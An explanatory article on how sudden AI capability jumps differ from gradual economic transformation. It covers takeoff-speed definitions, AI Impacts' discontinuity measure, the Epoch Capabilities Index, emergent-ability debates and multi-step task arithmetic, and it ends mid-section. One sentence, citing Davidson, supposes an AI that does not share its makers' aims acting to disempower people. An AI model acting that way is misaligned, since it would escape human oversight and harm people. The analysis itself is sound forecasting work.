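# Sudden capability jumps and gradual transformation in AI

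## How does passing human ability differ from transforming a society?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat trained people on many written tests of knowledge and reasoning, and several of the best-known results date only from 2024 and 2025. Economies and institutions usually change more slowly. A system can outperform every expert at a task this month, and most people who do that task for a living may still work much the same way next year. A test result covers one system under set conditions, whereas changing working life requires many separate organisations to buy the system, learn where it fails and rearrange their work around it.

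*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed cases in which AI overtook a documented expert score, and found that systems repeatedly went from well below the experts to level with them or better in one to two years. Experiments suggest that people should now move towards specifying, checking and overseeing what AI does, but the review found barely any sign of that move in labour-market data.

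These terms distinguish passing human ability from transforming a society. A capability threshold is a stated level of performance in some domain, such as that of the median worker or the best expert. A crossing is the first time a system meets a threshold under stated test conditions. The human range in a domain runs from a beginner's performance to the best human performance, and the human capability envelope is the upper limit of human performance in each domain. A jump is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. Diffusion is the spread of a capability's use and effects through people, firms and institutions. Transformation is broad change in output, work and institutions. A crossing need not involve a jump, since a system that improves at a steady rate will eventually pass any given threshold.

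### One test, several crossing dates

The date when AI passes human ability depends on which humans it is compared with. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, each with four possible answers. A median worker who never studied the subject and can only guess will score about 25%, and the best model of the time already scored 39%. Experts with doctoral-level training in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after the test's makers discounted slips that the experts themselves identified. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had reached 87.7%, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues collected. If scores had risen in a straight line between those two models, AI would have passed 65% after six or seven months and 74% after about nine. Scores actually rose in steps with each model release, so these months are only illustrative, but the choice of how to count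 experts' slips can move the crossing by a couple of months.

Neither expert figure is the score of the best single scientist, or of a team of specialists who correct one another. Both would presumably score higher, and someone would have to give them the test to determine when AI passed either one.

Developers' safety policies set another kind of threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie stricter safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cyber security. These thresholds depend on what a system would enable someone to do, and an examination score is weak evidence of that. A developer might judge that a system has reached such a threshold before it beats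 the best expert, or long afterwards.

Whether an AI system outperforms humans also depends on the conditions the humans work under. In a study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, a system built from several AI models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues, as doctors can at work. Time limits can reverse a result. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, the leading AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

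AI agents also match the best human results more often on some problems than on others. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared AI-designed methods with the best human result on each of six machine-learning problems. In 10 of 72 combinations of agent, problem and reference material, the agent's method equalled or beat the best human result. Eight of those 10 came from a single problem, sorting short texts by the emotion they express. On three problems, no agent matched the best human result, and on one forecasting problem, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

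Charts that draw one line marked "human" across many tests hide differences in which people the line represents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, takes its baselines from the reference scores published by each test's creators, with expert scores for GPQA and one other test. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, also use different human standards. Sarma and colleagues list one common definition based on the "typical human" in a profession and another based on the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

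### Continuous progress can be fast

The terms for the speed of change come from an older debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

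"Slow" is a misleading word for this. Output that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year, against roughly 3% for the world economy in recent decades. Christiano claimed that progress would be continuous, with each system somewhat better and more useful than the one before, but that it could still be extremely fast. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

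A comment in the online discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through an example in which AI can fully substitute for human labour, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. Human output starts at 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1 and human output grew a little, so the total more than doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3, and no four-year doubling has come before it. This takeoff counts as fast although the curve is just as smooth, because Christiano's test measures steepness, and a steep curve need not contain a break. The commenter once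 put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at 30% and later raised it to between 40% and 50%.

Progress is discontinuous if it departs abruptly from the earlier trend. It can be discontinuous without being fast overall, as when one sharp advance comes between long periods of little change. Whether a departure is large enough to count as a jump is usually judged by how many years of progress at the old rate it represents.

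### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Christiano's test is an imperfect guide to what AI can do because it measures output, which depends on AI's use as well as its ability. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, separated ability from impact in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson defined capabilities takeoff as how quickly AI's abilities improve around the level of AGI, and impact takeoff as how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows around that level.

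Davidson measures capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His full report for Open Philanthropy defines "readily" to mean that organisations would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable, and could complete them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the tasks. Organisations need not have actually automated the tasks. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add some $10 trillion a year, but economic statistics might show very little of this gain when AI first reaches that mark.

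Davidson estimated the length of this takeoff from how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) developers need to get from the 20% system to the 100% system, and how fast they can add it. His best guess was that they need four orders of magnitude more (a factor of 10,000), with anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone added half an order of magnitude a year, the takeoff would last about eight years. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up research on AI, gave about five years, and a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs gave a median of about three. Davidson personally put a 10% chance on a takeoff of less than three months and a 20% chance on one of more than ten years.

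Davidson expected impact to take longer than capability. If developers succeed in making AI that does what people intend, he thought about ten years would pass between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%. He reasoned that new technologies normally take decades to affect growth noticeably, that workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and that people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems with a good safety record. The ten-year figure comes from his judgement, because the model leaves out delays between development and deployment, and he said he held the view weakly. He also gave reasons why the change might be faster. Laboratories might keep their best systems for their own research and later release far stronger ones all at once, and very capable systems might help people get past regulatory and organisational barriers.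 Within AI research, he expected impact to follow capability closely.

Sarma and colleagues add a stage, deployment, between when a capability first exists and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses historical examples to distinguish three scales of change. Nuclear weapons fundamentally altered war and diplomacy but had few economic uses. Electricity spread into almost every sector. The industrial revolution changed the course of growth and human welfare as a whole. In all three cases the change was "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. A record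 score on a test does not meet that standard, and neither does a popular product that its users could drop next year. The nuclear case also shows that a technology can have extreme effects in one field without broad transformation.

### Four combinations

Capability and effects can each arrive abruptly or slowly, which gives four combinations.

| | Effects arrive abruptly | Effects arrive over a long period |
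|---|---|---|
| **Capability arrives abruptly** | A new ability appears, and the activities it touches change within months | Test results leap, while most workplaces look the same for years |
| **Capability arrives gradually** | Results follow the known trend, while use spreads suddenly | Results and use both creep upwards, and the change is plain only in hindsight |

If an AI capability arrived abruptly but its effects took a long time, test results would show a new ability within one or two model releases, while wages and output would show nothing unusual. Part of the advance may also stay inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would then see little of it until a developer decided to deploy it.

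AI capabilities could improve gradually and still change society abruptly. No single model would surprise people who track the trend, but firms would put each modest improvement to use quickly, and the economy would change a great deal. A steep fall in the price of using AI could have the same effect.

If capability and effects both arrive abruptly, the consequences follow the first warning almost immediately. This would happen if a laboratory released greatly improved systems after a long silence. According to Davidson, it would also happen if AI did not share its makers' aims and acted to disempower people, because human decisions about deployment would no longer delay its impact.

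The electrification of American factories is the standard example of slow transformation. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and a manager living through those decades could not have named the year electricity changed manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since suppliers can distribute software almost instantly.

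A country may show several of these patterns at once. Effects are heterogeneous when they differ by task, firm, sector and country, and extended when they last for years or decades. Capability can be heterogeneous too. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. The paper's example is AI solving old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

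Passing human ability and transforming a society call for different policies. A government that fears a sudden hazard in one field, such as a system that finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, needs pre-release tests, repair teams and limits on access in place before AI passes human ability in that field. A government that expects a long change in work needs good employment statistics, as well as training and benefit rules that it can revise for many years. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures follow evidence of capability, and that labour and education policy follow observed economic effects. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would force a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own.

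The advice to wait for employment figures before acting on labour is sound only if AI's effects are spread over a long period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change. If so, a labour ministry that waits for the figures will face the highest costs when it has the least time to respond.

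## How is a jump measured, and how common are large ones?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as it explains in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. As a formula:

size of jump in years = (new value − trend value at that date) ÷ yearly rate of the trend

The trend value is the last record plus whatever the old rate would have added since. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new development raises the record to 800. The trend value is 610, so the new record is 190 units above it. At two units a year, that is a jump of 95 years. Because the trend value keeps rising even when the record doesn't, a field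 that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one step is not counted as having jumped.

### A worked example from computer chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association used to play chess programs against one another and publish their Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The top program's rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. At that rate, the top rating would have reached about 2,992 at the end of 2008. The leader at that date, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,238, which was 246 points above the trend, equal to 4.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

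AI Impacts' general discussion of jumps dates this event to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years of progress, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and puts it at four years. Both estimates of its size fit the ratings, since the whole gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the old rate, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed.

Some of the gain came from faster test hardware. The association's leading programs had run on the same type of computer since 2001, and some moved to a much faster one just as Deep Rybka 3 arrived. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. Without those points, the new record would have been worth about three years of progress, or two years ahead of the trend. The lead was also temporary, as the top rating hardly moved for the next few years and was back on the 1984–2007 trend line by the end of 2012.

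### Ten large jumps in 37 trends

AI Impacts also applied its measure to the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update on that work, reported results for 37 trends, though its summary and the full study both give 38. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it was worth more than 100. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

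Ten events each produced a robust jump of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War that could fire 25 miles into the air
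- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for a jump of that size to mean much.

About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. That share is a poor guide to technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for abrupt progress. It collected around ninety suggestions, some through a public bounty, and favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. The full study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), therefore treats its counts as a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined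 some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is a poor guide to modern fields because some of the records go back thousands of years with very few data points.

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a desirable feature of a product, such as a ship's size, rather than its main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting those that were not robust, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. One determined builder can produce an extremely large ship whether or not anyone needs it. For example, the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for laying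 cable.

Only two of the trends concerned AI: the chess record and the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Neither had a jump of ten years. The neural network AlexNet won ImageNet in 2012 by a wide margin. It was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend was just two years long. A ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI, where many tests are less than ten years old and an advance of one year can matter to a government or a firm.

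Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and people who treat a jump in AI as a single lucky advance will often underestimate the progress that follows.

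### How the curve and the metric change the answer

Using the formula requires choosing the shape of the trend. AI Impacts normally fitted either a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage. With those shapes, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows between six and eleven jumps, depending on how size is measured. The data look closer to a hyperbola, a curve that grows by an ever-larger percentage and reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. The warships show no jumps of ten years or more when measured against a hyperbola.

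The *Great Eastern* was likewise about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbola reached infinity roughly that many years later, so even a far bigger ship could hardly have been further ahead of it. That curve fitted past data well but forecast badly, since it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger on many measures. A good fit to earlier data therefore doesn't settle which curve to use. The same advance in AI can look like a jump to someone who extrapolates a straight line but continuous to someone who already expects progress to accelerate.

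The choice of metric can matter even more. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this ratio rose from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. AI Impacts calculated that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But nuclear weapons were not clearly better than conventional explosives in explosive power per dollar, though AI Impacts considers the cost evidence weak.

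AI Impacts argues that measures close to economic value should be smoother than technical ones, because people put more effort into advances that promise an outsized gain. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would leap, but buyers would also pay far more for the gun, so the value they got for each dollar would change much less. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, is an example of such heavy spending, at around $23 billion in 2018 prices. AI Impacts says that the argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it.

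One objection to relying on cost is that it misses why nuclear weapons mattered. They changed war because a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which could not be foreseen from the price of a ton of blast. A physicist who knew how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits could have foreseen the scale of the change much better than someone extending a chart of explosives. Choosing the metric afterwards is also risky, because with enough candidates one can nearly always find a measure that changed smoothly through an event, and then no event could count as a jump. It is just as easy to find a measure that does show a jump, and AI Impacts excluded obscure measures that someone might construct for that purpose.

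Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different consequences. Value for money is the better guide to how much an invention will raise output, while a military planner needs to know what an enemy can do at any price. It makes sense to choose a metric that suits the decision, and to do so before the result is known. Even a narrow technical metric can leave out important limits. The first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of a short message by about 2,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

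### Time taken to cross the human range

A jump's size also differs from the time AI takes to cross the human range. AI Impacts estimated this time for several tasks.

| Task | AI reaches beginner level | AI reaches or passes the top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 (untrained people) | 2015 (a trained person) | 3 |

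The end dates for the board games depend on what counts as beating the best player. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses the year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never defeated him. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the first year a program's rating exceeded the highest human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and ending the count in that year would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The count starts in 1957, a date taken from a published chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

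AI took over thirty years to cross the range of human performance in Go, but AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, went from beating a leading champion to clear superiority over the best player in about nineteen months. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October 2017, a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used that result to date when AI passed the best human, since winning one match does not prove that a program is the better player overall. If the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would probably have won more than half.

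The three years for ImageNet cover a narrower range of people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) based the beginner's level on five people, the researchers and a few friends, whose median error rate was 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, although the best of the five had an error rate of only 11%. The upper level was the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on several hundred photographs, and a neural network reached about 4.5% in 2015. Labelling photographs has no professional champions, so nobody knows how well the most talented people could do after years of training. Part of the contrast with chess therefore comes from comparing AI with a practised amateur on ImageNet and with a world champion in chess.

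The time AI takes to cross the human range doesn't show whether there was a jump. In chess, that range spans about 2,100 points, from 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest human rating. The exceptional gain of 2008 would have covered only about a seventh of it, and it came two years after programs had passed the best human rating. On ImageNet, AI crossed the measured human range in three years without a ten-year jump.

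### Reading a jump from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chess programs all play the same game, but general-purpose AI models take many different tests, known as benchmarks, and strong models soon score close to 100% on the older ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, among other things. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs.

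Few models have taken all 41 tests, so the method depends on overlaps. If two models have both taken one test and only one of them has taken another, the shared test helps to place all the scores on the same scale. The ECI assumes that each model has one level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

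A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by computer, using only the test scores, not release dates or computing power. This produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true capability if the statistical model is right. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

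A leap on one test may not be a jump in capability, because scores rise faster on tests with steeper slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If capability grew by 14 points a year, AI would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only eleven months on ARC-AGI.

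Epoch AI found that the record score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that the values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

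"Months ahead of trend" applies AI Impacts' formula on a shorter timescale. At 14 points a year, one month of progress equals about 1.2 points. GPT-5.4 Pro held the record in March 2026 with 158.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.7 seven weeks later. At the trend rate, the record would have reached 160.4 by then, so GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.3 points ahead, or about one month. But its 90% interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, or from one month behind the trend to nearly four months ahead. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the previous record or in the trend's slope. A lead of a month or two on the ECI is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

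The arrival of reasoning models is a stronger candidate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130 in June 2024, and by December OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the record would have been about 134, which puts o1 about 13 months ahead. Uncertainty in o1's score widens this only to between 10 and 15 months. The estimate depends much more on when the faster pace of 15 points a year began. If it had already begun in April 2024, o1 was only about four months ahead. In either case, the ECI shows clearly that progress sped up during 2024.

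Since then progress on the ECI has been fast and fairly even. None of the 13 successive records from September 2024 to June 2026 came more than about a month and a half ahead of a straight line fitted to them. Because the line is fitted to those same records, it somewhat understates how surprising any of them would have been at the time. The dates are release dates, and a laboratory may have had a model for months before releasing it.

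The ECI can miss a jump in a single field because it combines results from many fields. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. Similarly, a general model could improve greatly in one subject but rise only a little on the index. A steady ECI therefore cannot rule out a jump in a field such as cyber security, which needs its own index.

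## Why can steady progress produce a sudden crossing?

A model's score on a task can jump even when the model is improving steadily. Six mechanisms can produce a sudden crossing. In some, the system itself changes abruptly, while in others the jump comes from how people measure it or from what outsiders can see. The mechanisms also differ in how much warning an earlier measurement could have given.

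### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known claim that language models gain abilities suddenly comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its basic design was to blame. Google's PaLM, with a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

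In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most such jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and a scorer accepts only a perfect answer:

probability of a perfect answer = p⁵

Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small tests make the jump look more sudden. At p = 0.2, the model gets all five digits right about once in 3,000 attempts, so a test of 100 questions will almost certainly show a score of zero.

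Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens (small pieces of text), the sudden rise became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct.

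Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. When they scored Google's LaMDA models on the probability assigned to the right option, the jumps they examined disappeared.

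Later research supports the critique for some tasks but not all. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found abilities that appear only once a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. This threshold remained under continuous scoring. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On some of the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend or got worse as models improved, so not all 28 are jumps. Some patterns also changed with the set-up. One test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean trend in another that trained on some of the same data.

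Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that keeps part of both positions. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains only one model at each size is likely to see that jump.

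The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone did not create them. They also randomly reset part of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times, trained each copy further, and found a similar split. When a general multiple-choice test made up 10% of the new training data, some copies learned to answer in the right format, while the scores of others stayed near zero. When the test made up more than 20%, all 80 copies learned the format. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so these experiments used small or partly reset models, and nobody knows how often training runs of frontier models split this way.

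A sudden change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes "grokking", in which a network soon gets its training examples right but does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply. Researchers who examined networks trained on a simple form of arithmetic found that a general method had been developing throughout that long period, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance on new examples rose sharply once the general method took over. Grokking occurs almost entirely in narrow tasks of this sort, and studies have not shown that its numerical results carry over to the training of large language models.

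Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A jump under all-or-nothing scoring may therefore come from the measurement, the system or both. Rescoring the same answers with partial credit is an easy way to start finding out which.

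### Tasks with many steps

Five digits make a short chain. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, may need fifty correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first two both succeed with probability p × p, and so on, which gives for n steps:

probability of completing the task = pⁿ

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps at which the system succeeds half the time, n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

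| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Number of steps with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | about 693 |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the error rate to a tenth and raises success over 50 steps from about 0.5% to about 60%. How sudden this rise is depends on how fast the error rate falls. If it started at 10% and halved every year, success over 50 steps would go from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53% in three years. If it halved every three months, the same rise would take nine months. The same arithmetic is the simplest model of the success-duration curve, which relates how long a task takes a person to how often an AI system completes it.

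When imperfect work is still useful, the jump comes mostly from how the work is measured. A report with three wrong figures out of fifty, for example, is still a useful draft. But one false step makes a mathematical proof invalid, so for such work the system does become useful quite suddenly, even though its ability at each step has grown smoothly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step of every task. Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the same formula for digits, acknowledge that this is not true. If errors are concentrated in certain tasks, the formula underestimates success. Suppose a system makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets each step right with probability 0.8 in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 0.9, but it completes about half of all 50-step tasks instead of the 0.5% the formula predicts.

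Error correction changes the result even more. If a system notices and repairs a share c of its errors, and its checks do no damage, the formula becomes:

probability of completing the task = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With p at 0.90 and c at 0.9, the failure rate per step drops from 10% to 1%, and success over 50 steps is again about 60%. A system could therefore achieve the whole rise by learning to check its work, even if its first attempts didn't improve, and anyone tracking only first attempts would miss the cause.

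Errors can also lead to further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that 20%, 48% and 33% of AI agents' failures on three tests resembled this pattern, as when an agent repeats an earlier mistake until the whole attempt fails. The paper acknowledges that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. Later errors matter only if the first can be repaired, because they make the agent less likely to recover.

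### The last bottleneck

Most jobs need several skills, and one weak skill can make the others useless. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay by Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes how this leads to sudden advances. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole system. AI developers concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, Mollick writes, "everything behind it comes flooding through".

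His example is slide presentations. For over a year, AI systems had been able to read a set of sources, summarise them accurately and choose a theme. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were rather dull. In late 2025 Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, became good enough to draw each slide as a single picture with readable text. Google's NotebookLM could then produce finished presentations in almost any style, although the intellectually demanding part of the work had hardly changed.

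This mechanism produces a real jump in the whole workflow, though most of its components may have improved gradually or not at all. The slides are a mild case, since AI could already make plain ones and users could not yet edit the new ones. Removing one bottleneck may also expose another. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, reproduced twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take one person about twelve years. The system still could not email the original researchers for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases.

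Mollick expects little warning of such advances, yet he advises readers to watch the bottlenecks rather than the benchmarks. Both can be right because testing each component separately can show that a workflow lacks only one thing, but not when a laboratory will supply it.

### New methods and more computation

A new training method can produce a jump in the system itself, moving it off its earlier trend. One such method is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one general design. AI Impacts discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with the same system, but had not investigated it. It asks whether anyone had previously put much effort into that goal. If nobody had, a sudden advance would be weak evidence about progress in fields where thousands of people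 are competing.

More computing power alone is a less likely cause. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it, so a jump requires the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly. Reasoning models are arguably such a case. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, trained them to work through problems at length, which made extra computation at answer time much more useful. Their arrival in 2024 is also the clearest candidate for a jump on the ECI.

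A method may also not help until models are large enough. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. In one study, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A developer who tried either method on a small model would have dropped the method. These thresholds can change, however. Other researchers soon produced the same instruction-following in smaller models with a different design.

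### A narrow human range

AI can also pass from beginner to expert quickly because the distance between them is short:

time to cross the human range = width of the range ÷ rate of progress

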